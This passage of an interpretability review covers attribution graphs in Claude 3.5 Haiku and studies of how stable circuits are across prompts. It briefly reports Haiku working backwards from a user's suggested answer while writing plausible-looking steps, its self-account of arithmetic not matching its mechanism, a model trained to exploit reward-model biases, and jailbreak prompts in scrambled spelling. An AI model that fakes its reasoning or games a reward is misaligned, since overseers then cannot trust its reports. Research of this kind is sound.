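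Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The method ignores the arrows' signs and turns the arrows into each node into shares that add up to 1, here 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15. It then multiplies the shares along each path to the output. If the "ends in 5" feature supplies 40% of the input to the output "95", the "6 plus 9" feature has an influence of 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 through that path. With all the shares in a matrix S, one formula adds up the paths of every length:

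B = S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and Sⁿ covers the paths with n steps. The researchers delete the nodes with little total influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the amount of behaviour explained by 20%. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, which could reach the same output in a different way from the original, so the last step is to intervene on the original model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from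 Dallas to Austin, so two routes contributed to this one answer.

In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature, measured how much another changed, and compared the size of the change with the influence calculated from the graph. The two had a rank correlation of 0.72.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic suits this method because researchers can check a feature on every input of interest. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. They had mislabelled several features when they relied on samples of ordinary text, so labels may also be wrong in subjects where no such complete check exists.

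For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

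Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku confidently answer 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92 (from 6 + 6), but Haiku answered 91.

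The last-digit path needs a feature for a specific pair of digits because no single feature can recognise a sum directly. A feature adds up its evidence from the first number, u, and from the second, v, and is active if the total passes a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 always add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

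Suppose a feature adds up a contribution from each number and is active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, because the two totals in each pair add up to the same amount. The model therefore has to detect particular pairs first and merge them afterwards.

Haiku's explanation of the calculation was different. When the researchers asked how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method taught in school. The graph for the 95 in that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model was trained. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process. A model's description of its method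 is therefore poor evidence about how it will behave on the next problem.

The same parts were active in very different texts. The feature for a 6 plus a 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to work out the year. Volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Such reuse makes behaviour easier to predict, because testing a part in one setting gives some evidence about what it does in others.

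But the context still determines what the model does with the part's output. For the code "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9". Other features respond to the unfinished multiplication and use the 9 as an intermediate step, and the model correctly gives 27.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found a similar pattern in the ordinary neurons of four open models, so it does not depend on transcoders. They worked mainly on Llama 3 8B, with problems such as "226 − 68 =". They first found the circuit by activation patching, copying in activations from problems with different answers. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model build the answer. About 200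 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to do this.

Each of these neurons applies a rule of thumb, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to different features, such as the first number being even. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer. The team sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these.

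These neurons affect the answers they were expected to affect. When the team switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, they used the numbers in each problem to predict which neurons would matter. Switching off 25 of these per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. So the neurons that matter differ from problem to problem, but researchers can often predict them from the problem itself.

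Explaining which problems the model gets wrong proved much harder. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected errors to come from problems with too few. The total contribution to the correct answer's score was slightly smaller for the wrong answers.

Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's method for addition as a "graph of heuristics" because their tracing also shows how the rules connect. Every sum activates a different combination of parts, but there are far fewer parts than sums, so a tester can check some of the computation without trying every sum. Two-digit addition has only 100 pairs of last digits, and checking those would cover much of the last-digit path. But it would not cover the step that combines the paths, where a slightly wrong estimate of the sum's size could still change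 the answer.

### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs had the same outline in all three languages. Shared features represented smallness and finding an opposite, while separate features tracked the language and selected its word for "large". When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the right language each time. To get this result, they had to set the synonym features to six times their activation in the original prompt, which is unnaturally strong.

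Of the 27 features in the shared part of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. So the influential features varied more across prompts than the active ones.

In a wider comparison, the researchers took paragraphs on many subjects, along with their translations, and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the sets of features active anywhere in each version. Features near the start and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially when the languages had different alphabets. English still had a special role, because the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to its translations.

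These results seem at odds with Chen and colleagues' finding that the neurons behind correct answers barely overlap between languages. However, the studies used different models and units. Chen and colleagues also chose neurons for their influence on the answer, and in Haiku, too, influence varied more than activity. Two languages could therefore use many of the same features and still depend on mostly different neurons for the final choice.

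### Familiar and unfamiliar names

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a record of such a person. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. The graphs suggest that Haiku declines by default. The chat format itself activates "can't answer" features, and a famous name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

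This mechanism suggests that wrong answers are likely when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't, because the "known answer" features respond to the name. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough led the model to decline to answer. A test that used only invented names would miss this failure, because it happens with familiar names. The account is incomplete, however. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than any natural activation.

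A prompt's format matters as well as its content. Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt had no chat formatting. Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer case in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. A feature for those biases was active on all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as chats, but on only one of them without that formatting.

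### When similar questions use different mechanisms

Will Douglas Heaven's article "The new biologists", in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026) issue, is about researchers who study language models as if they were aliens. According to Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, a summary of the article for the news site TechSpot, Anthropic researchers found that a model used different mechanisms to judge the correct statement "bananas are yellow" and the incorrect statement "bananas are red". It did not check both against the same stored information about bananas, as one might expect.

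The same could hold for stating a fact and judging it, so that one mechanism produces the answer "yellow" and another produces the verdict that "bananas are yellow" is true. Nothing would then force the two answers to agree. People usually treat contradictory answers as a sign of confusion or dishonesty, but that assumes a single belief behind both. The answers may nearly always agree, since the training text is mostly consistent about bananas, but a tester who has checked one form of a question still has to check the other. Jeffrey gives no numbers, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

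Lindsey and colleagues tested a related case more thoroughly. They asked Haiku to write out two calculations, and gave it an answer the user claimed to have reached for each. One required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can work out, and the other required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't. Both written solutions looked like ordinary working. The graphs showed that the square root was derived from the number in the question, but the cosine was derived from the user's suggested answer. That answer was 4 and the next step was to multiply by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8.

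The researchers predicted from the graphs that changing the suggestion would change only the second answer. They were right, and the cosine solution ended at whatever number the user had proposed while the square root stayed correct. Here, one graph per problem was enough to predict how the model would respond to new versions, which the written working alone would not have revealed.

### Where the graphs fail

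Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from those successes, and they call this a biased sample. Tidy mechanisms may therefore be typical only of prompts the method handles well.

The reconstruction error matters most on unusual prompts. In one test, a user wrote a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such text is very different from the transcoder's usual input. This is a serious weakness for prediction, because testers most need to forecast results on unfamiliar inputs.

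Freezing attention also hides part of the computation, because the graph shows what an attention head moved from one token to another but not why the head attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter beside 1945 but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. Freezing can also change the result of an intervention. In one experiment, Haiku had started to comply with a disguised harmful request, and the researchers switched off the features that mark the start of a new sentence. The model mostly refused outright when attention was frozen, but kept complying when attention was free to adjust.

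Two graphs can also differ more than the computations they represent. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Different features did the same job in different contexts, and the problem was worse in larger transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the overlap they find between prompts as a lower bound on the true overlap.

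A missing feature is just as hard to interpret. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for the planned rhyme word were active before the line began in about half of the poems studied. In the other half, either the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the word. Graphs show only active features, so they also leave out cases where an answer depends on a feature staying off, such as the "can't answer" features in the Michael Jordan example. The researchers had to compare pairs of prompts to find these cases.

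Finally, the substitute drifts from the original after an intervention. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over many layers. A graph is therefore a better guide to a change's immediate effect than to its effect on the model's final layers.

### Extensions since 2025

Other researchers can now make these graphs for popular open models with a free library, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The website Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring the graphs, along with replications by researchers from several organisations. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for working with cross-layer transcoders at larger scale.

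Labelling remains slow. Anthropic's researchers say a trained reader can usually get the overall picture of a graph in one or two hours, and checking it takes longer. That makes it hard to build graphs for thousands of prompts, as a tester would want. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping, and includes a first attempt at searching many graphs for interesting ones. The evidence for its method so far comes from one model and 15 reference graphs. The grouping also doesn't use each feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its connections to other features.

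*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that takes images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators and tests it on a problem seen in the recordings, that active neurons are not always influential. The test was to override the colour that a generator habitually gives an object. Features chosen from an attribution graph changed the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than features chosen because they were active together. The results carried over fully to a second version of the same generator but only partly to a different generator, SD3.5-medium, where features chosen from the graph still destroyed a third of the objects.

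## Comparing circuits across many prompts of the same task

An attribution graph explains a model's answer to a single prompt. To predict how a model will answer new prompts, researchers more often look for one circuit that covers a whole task, such as addition, and assume the model will use it on new examples. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested this assumption by comparing the circuits a model uses on hundreds or thousands of prompts.

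### Finding one circuit for a whole dataset

The best-studied task is indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The task suits circuit research because a program can generate thousands of prompts by swapping names, places and objects, and because even GPT-2 Small can do the task.

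Researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are its components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks), and a connection runs from each component to every later one that reads what it added to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 connections and Llama 3.1 8B about a million. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, set out the usual procedure:

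1. Collect several hundred examples of the task and pair each with a corrupted version that has a different answer. For the sentence above, Mary could give the apple, so that the answer is "John".
2. On each example, score every connection by replacing what it carries with what it carries on the corrupted version, and measure how much the output changes. Testing a million connections one at a time is slow, so most methods estimate all the scores together from gradients.
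3. Average each connection's scores over all the examples.
4. Keep the connections with the highest averages, often the top few per cent, and measure the circuit's faithfulness on new examples.

The formula for faithfulness is

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with every other connection fixed at its corrupted value, and ∅ is the model with all its connections corrupted. Suppose m is 3 for the full model, −3 for the corrupted one and 1.8 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (1.8 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.8, which is a common target. A circuit that beats the full model scores above 1, and one that does worse than the corrupted model scores below 0.

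The third step assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. If a connection scores 10 on 5% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5, so it ranks below a connection that scores 1 on every prompt. The finished circuit may leave it out, even though it decides the answer for those 5%. If half the prompts rely on one mechanism and half on another, the average may keep both, producing a circuit that no single prompt uses.

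Connection scores differ a lot between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) replaced GPT-2 Small's connections one at a time to get an exact score for each. Across prompts from the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often close to half its mean.

### How much of a circuit recurs

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each example by keeping the 10% of units with the highest scores, and then counted how often each unit turned up. They defined a task's circuit, S, as the units that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to S:

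reuse = the average, over all examples i, of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Here Cᵢ is the circuit of example i, and the bars count units. Suppose four prompts have circuits of four units each:

| Prompt | Its circuit | Share that belongs to S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 4/4 |
| 2 | a, b, c, e | 3/4 |
| 3 | a, b, d, f | 3/4 |
| 4 | a, c, d, g | 3/4 |

Units a, b, c and d each appear in at least two of the four circuits, so they make up S, and reuse is 13/16, or 81%. If S included only units that appear in every circuit, it would contain just a, and reuse would be 25%.

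Li and Subramani applied this to 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For the same models and prompts, median reuse was 88.6% when the units were components and 3.9% when they were individual neurons. The amount of variation therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts a researcher compares.

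The component figure is weaker evidence that the circuits are similar than it seems. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a circuit of the top 10% contains 23. Only 26 of the 234 are feed-forward blocks, but these blocks made up at least 93.5% of the circuits that one scoring method found in the two Gemma models. With so few blocks, two circuits will share most of them whatever the prompts are. The neuron figure is low but well above chance, because no neuron would appear in half of the circuits if they were random. In the model with the fewest neurons, an example's circuit has about 22,900 neurons, so 3.9% is about 900 neurons.

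To test whether the recurring components matter, the researchers set all of them to zero. On most tasks, accuracy fell much further than when they zeroed a random set of the same size and mix of component types. In Boolean logic, components also recurred from example to example, but zeroing them reduced accuracy only slightly more than zeroing random ones.

They then checked whether a circuit is specific to its task, by comparing the fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit with the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. For component circuits the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. For neuron circuits it was 29.4 and 26.8 points. (The neuron circuit for indirect objects was an odd case, because ablating it left accuracy on that task unchanged.)

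A researcher who knows the component circuit for addition can predict fairly well which components will matter for the next sum, but mostly because the same components also matter for other tasks, such as science questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits: 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mainly to the first token, as many heads do in models with massive activations. Neuron circuits are much more specific to a task, but they rarely repeat from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model, and found them about as task-specific as neurons and similarly unlikely to repeat.

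A circuit can be predictable even when little of it is reused across prompts. Nikankin and colleagues could often tell from the numbers in a sum which neurons would matter.

### The same heads with different jobs

We can learn little about what a component does just from seeing it recur. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) studied this by giving models the same facts with different instructions. Each prompt specifies whether there are links from A to B, B to C, and A to C. One instruction is to check whether both links on the route through B are present, and another is to check whether the direct link is present.

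The researchers slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured the response in later layers. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, switching from the first instruction to the second more than doubled one head's influence on a later head. The switch also cut that head's influence on a later point in the residual stream by about a fifth. The pattern of influence changed with the instruction in all five models they tested.

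In a second experiment, the researchers changed the models' activations and kept the written prompt the same. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they averaged the early activations over prompts that asked about fact 2 and subtracted the average over prompts that asked about fact 1. They then added this difference to the activations of a prompt that asked about fact 1. They also made the reverse edit. Across both directions, the models gave the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits never changed an answer. In Gemma, the share of one later head's response that depended on fact 2 rose by 79 percentage points, and in another head by 97.

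For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how a change in one head's output carries over to a later head, both before and after the edit, and used these estimates to predict how the later head would respond when a fact changed. The estimate for the model's current state had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two estimates in Gemma, but only 5.0% lower in Qwen. Both estimates came from the same prompt they were used on, so the result does not show that anyone could predict the response on a new prompt. Still, a researcher who studied a head under one instruction could misjudge what it does under another.

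No single head accounted for the switch. Restoring either of two later heads to its original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer.

### Testing a circuit on a variant of its own task

Rai and colleagues tested how well a circuit for one version of a task works on another version. Their four tasks were indirect objects, addition, entity binding, and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box (say, a key in box D and a rose in box C) and must then name the object in one of the boxes. In sequence completion, it reads a series of tokens that starts to repeat and should continue the repetition.

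The researchers wrote 32 variants that kept the task the same but changed its complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. For example, one variant of the indirect-object task has three people instead of two, and another has single letters instead of names. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections. They then measured its faithfulness on the test prompts of a second variant and compared it with that of the second variant's own circuit. They counted a failure only if the first circuit was less faithful by more than sampling noise could explain.

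The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. Its clearest failure was in transferring circuits between list positions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Faithfulness fell steadily as the positions moved further apart, so testing the circuit on only the first few items would have given some warning.

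The seven pairs that fail to transfer in either direction are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because the first variant's mechanism may include the second's, or the two may only partly overlap. All nine pairs for sequence completion transferred both ways, so changing a prompt's surface form does not always change the mechanism.

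The overlap in connections between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they transferred. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

High faithfulness also doesn't prove that a circuit implements a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and ran the standard procedure on Llama 3.1 8B as if they were one task. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least matching the separate circuits for each task (0.92 and 0.60). Yet the separate circuits failed on each other's tasks, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on entity binding. The mixed circuit had combined two mechanisms, with 15% of its connections appearing only in the addition circuit, 55% only in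 the entity-binding circuit, and 28% in both.

To fix this, they group similar prompts before averaging. They represent each prompt by the connections that make up 99% of its total score, compress that list to 20 numbers, and run a standard clustering algorithm on the results. Each group then gets its own circuit. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task.

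The remedy worked less well within a task. For the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions, the algorithm always put the two variants into mostly separate groups. But the circuits of those groups clearly divided the prompts between them in only four of the seven cases, and a random split produced a division in two cases. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than a random split. The researchers also told the algorithm how many groups to make within a task, which nobody would know for an unfamiliar set of prompts.

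### Tracing each prompt separately

Another approach is to trace a circuit for every prompt and then look for patterns. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this for the indirect-object task, using a method that needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. For a head that attends to some token, the method splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components, and each contribution into the directions that the head can read. It then removes the strongest pieces one by one until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention. The method repeats this for the heads that sent those signals, working back towards the input.

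The prompts came in 15 wordings and two name orders. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the recipient, Justin, is named first. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient, Kelly, is named second. GPT-2 Small's circuits formed two distinct clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. The circuits of Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. The property of a prompt that predicts which circuit the model will use therefore differs between these two models.

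Both of GPT-2 Small's clusters include the ninth attention head in layer 9, which copies the recipient's name to the output, but the head receives different signals in each cluster. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark the name as the second item of a pair, and the copying head uses that mark to find it. When the recipient comes first, that mark would point to the wrong name, and the head relies on vaguer cues about repeated structure. Franco and colleagues had one language model write these descriptions of the signals and another judge them. By a statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that fitted better than chance, compared with 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

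They repeated the experiment in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. The languages used many of the same components, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language. Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar mix in Haiku. Less closely related languages also had circuits that were further apart, with a correlation of 0.88, although this rests on only six language pairs.

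These clusters probably reflect real differences in computation, because random noise would not match name order or language so closely. But unlike Rai and colleagues, Franco and colleagues did not test whether one cluster's circuit would work on the other cluster's prompts.

### How much of the variation comes from the measurement

Two circuits can differ because the model computed differently or because the method for finding circuits is unreliable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates the variation that comes from drawing a new sample of prompts, from rewording the prompts, and from differences between individual prompts.

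The first source of variation is mostly the method used to find circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran a popular procedure, EAP-IG, on 100 resampled versions of the same dataset. Two of the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.561 on average, even though the model and the task had not changed. The gradient-based scores behind such circuits are noisier than exact ones, and their standard deviation across prompts often exceeded their mean.

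Wu and colleagues trace part of the trouble to how EAP-IG computes a score. The method moves the input from the corrupted version to the original in K small steps. At each step k it computes a gradient gₖ, which says how fast the output changes with the activation a that the connection carries. EAP-IG averages the gradients and multiplies by the total change in a. The method that Wu and colleagues propose, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in a during that same step:

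EAP-IG score = (g₁ + … + g_K)/K × (total change in a)

CEAP score = g₁·Δa₁ + … + g_K·Δa_K

Suppose an activation stays still in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 5, and rises by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. CEAP multiplies the gradient by the change at each step and adds the results, which gives 5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. This is how much the activation actually changed the output. In experiments with four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with about the same faithfulness.

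Faithfulness varies between prompts partly because of how it is calculated. Wu and colleagues divide the change in output that the circuit produces by the change that the full model produces, so the ideal score is 1. If the full model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, faithfulness is 11, although the gap between them is only 0.1. If the changes are 0.8 and 0.6, faithfulness is 0.75, which is much closer to 1, although the gap is twice as large. In their data, the prompts with extreme scores were usually those on which the full model's change was close to zero, so these scores are weak evidence about whether the circuit works.

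The choice of scoring method matters more than either. Li and Subramani used both EAP-IG and a newer method, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total contribution constant from layer to layer. On the same model and task, the two methods' component circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23, and their neuron circuits 0.16, whereas the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Comparing a relevance-patching circuit for addition with an EAP-IG circuit for science questions would therefore reveal more about the methods than about the tasks. Under both methods, though, components generally recurred and neurons generally did not.

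Smaller choices can matter as much. When Méloux and colleagues changed settings such as whether to sum the scores or take their median, some circuits for the same task in Llama 3.2 1B overlapped by less than 0.1 with the most typical one. But these circuits were tiny and often reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how the model works. Those for the indirect-object task had 3 to 12 connections, and their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts.

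Two circuits that both perform a task well can also differ. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a second indirect-object circuit, penalising reuse of connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each circuit favoured the right name over the wrong one on every prompt when all other connections were set to zero. They conclude that many mechanisms for a task coexist in a model and that no single circuit is "the" mechanism. The experiment shows that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being unique. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses both circuits, since the search selected each set of connections for its ability to do the task alone.

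In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also compute differently. They used a simple copying task, in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must produce the word that comes next. They built the sequences from rare words in one condition and from increasingly common words in others, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

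The circuits looked specialised for word frequency, but their connections largely worked across frequencies. In the largest model, two circuits for words of the same frequency had an overlap of 0.385, against 0.366 for different frequencies, a small difference but larger than chance. Adding the connections found for only one frequency to those common to all conditions improved accuracy on the other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on that frequency. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation.

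To check that their tests could find a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests detected both mechanisms. But the study did not look at separate token positions or at features within a component, where Franco and colleagues found most of their differences. The results also depend on using a stricter test than many studies do. Those studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points here and hid the problem.

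A circuit's failure to transfer to other prompts is therefore better evidence of a second mechanism than low overlap between circuits. By that standard, the entity-binding circuit's failure on later items reflects a real change in the model's computation, and the 0.561 overlap between circuits found on resampled datasets mostly reflects the procedure used to find them.

### One circuit per task, per template or per prompt

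Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The prompts came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. The researchers argue that a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal" because the possible templates are unlimited. They add that anyone who adjusts a circuit to change a model's behaviour cannot be sure what will happen with an unseen template. In one of their examples, a patch that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs on another.

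They also tested whether simpler models would avoid the problem, using models that OpenAI researchers had trained with most weights set to zero. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but circuits for different tasks did too. The sparser models may therefore just use fewer parts, each for more tasks.

The argument for giving up on complete circuits depends on new templates continuing to bring new circuits. So far, some cases seem to need only a few. All the agreement templates fell into two groups, and in GPT-2 Small, 15 wordings of the indirect-object task needed only one circuit for each name order. If the number of groups stops growing as researchers add templates, a modest set of circuits could cover nearly everything users send. Pythia-160M is less encouraging because it had many clusters. Nobody has yet shown how the number of groups grows with the number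 of templates for any task.

Resampling gives another reason for caution about how much wording matters. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, higher than between circuits from resampled data. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues report the sharpest split. Averaging over a whole dataset before comparing circuits could also hide a split between templates, as it hid the two tasks in the mixture of addition and entity binding.

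Several researchers have proposed studying units smaller than the task. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, rather than the prompts a person would group together. Rai and colleagues propose one circuit for each group of prompts. Franco and colleagues trace circuits for single prompts. *Query Circuits* (2025) does the same, and found that an average of 1.3% of a model's connections could recover about 60% of its performance on a single exam question. Méloux and colleagues would keep the task but report a range of possible circuits, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

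Each of these has a drawback for predicting behaviour. A circuit for one prompt avoids the averaging problem but gives no information about the next prompt. A circuit for a group helps only if someone can tell which group a new prompt belongs to, which Rai and colleagues list as an open problem. Identifying the group is easy for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, because anyone can see which name comes first, but it would be much harder for an open-ended request to a chatbot.

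Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, offers some evidence that such groups are worth finding. He split addition into 64 types of problem by the length of each number, from one to eight digits, and scored every connection in Gemma 2 2B on each type. He kept all the scores, rather than only the top few per cent, and compared types by the correlation between their rankings of the connections. With a cut-off of 0.6 on this correlation, the types formed about five families, including one where the first number was longer and one where the second was.

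The families matched differences in accuracy. Swapping a long number and a short one sometimes changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20%, though a model that added by one general method should do equally well in either order. Accuracy fell smoothly within a family as the numbers got longer, but dropped sharply between some neighbouring types in different families.

The number of families depends on the cut-off. At 0.4 there was only one family, and near 1 every type formed its own. Sun also measured accuracy on all 64 types, so the study shows that circuits and accuracy change together, but it did not use the circuits to predict accuracy on untested problems.

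## Rewording a question: what changes inside when the answer changes

A model can use different circuits for two prompts and still give the same answer, so comparing circuits alone does not show when a difference matters to a user. In rewording experiments, researchers rephrase a question without changing its meaning and check whether the model still gets it right. If they also record the activations, they can look for what changed inside the model when the answer changed.

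### How often wording changes the answer

Sensitivity to wording became widely known with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The model's accuracy varied greatly with the phrasing of a prompt and the order of its examples, according to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026). In 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported that trivial formatting changes could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

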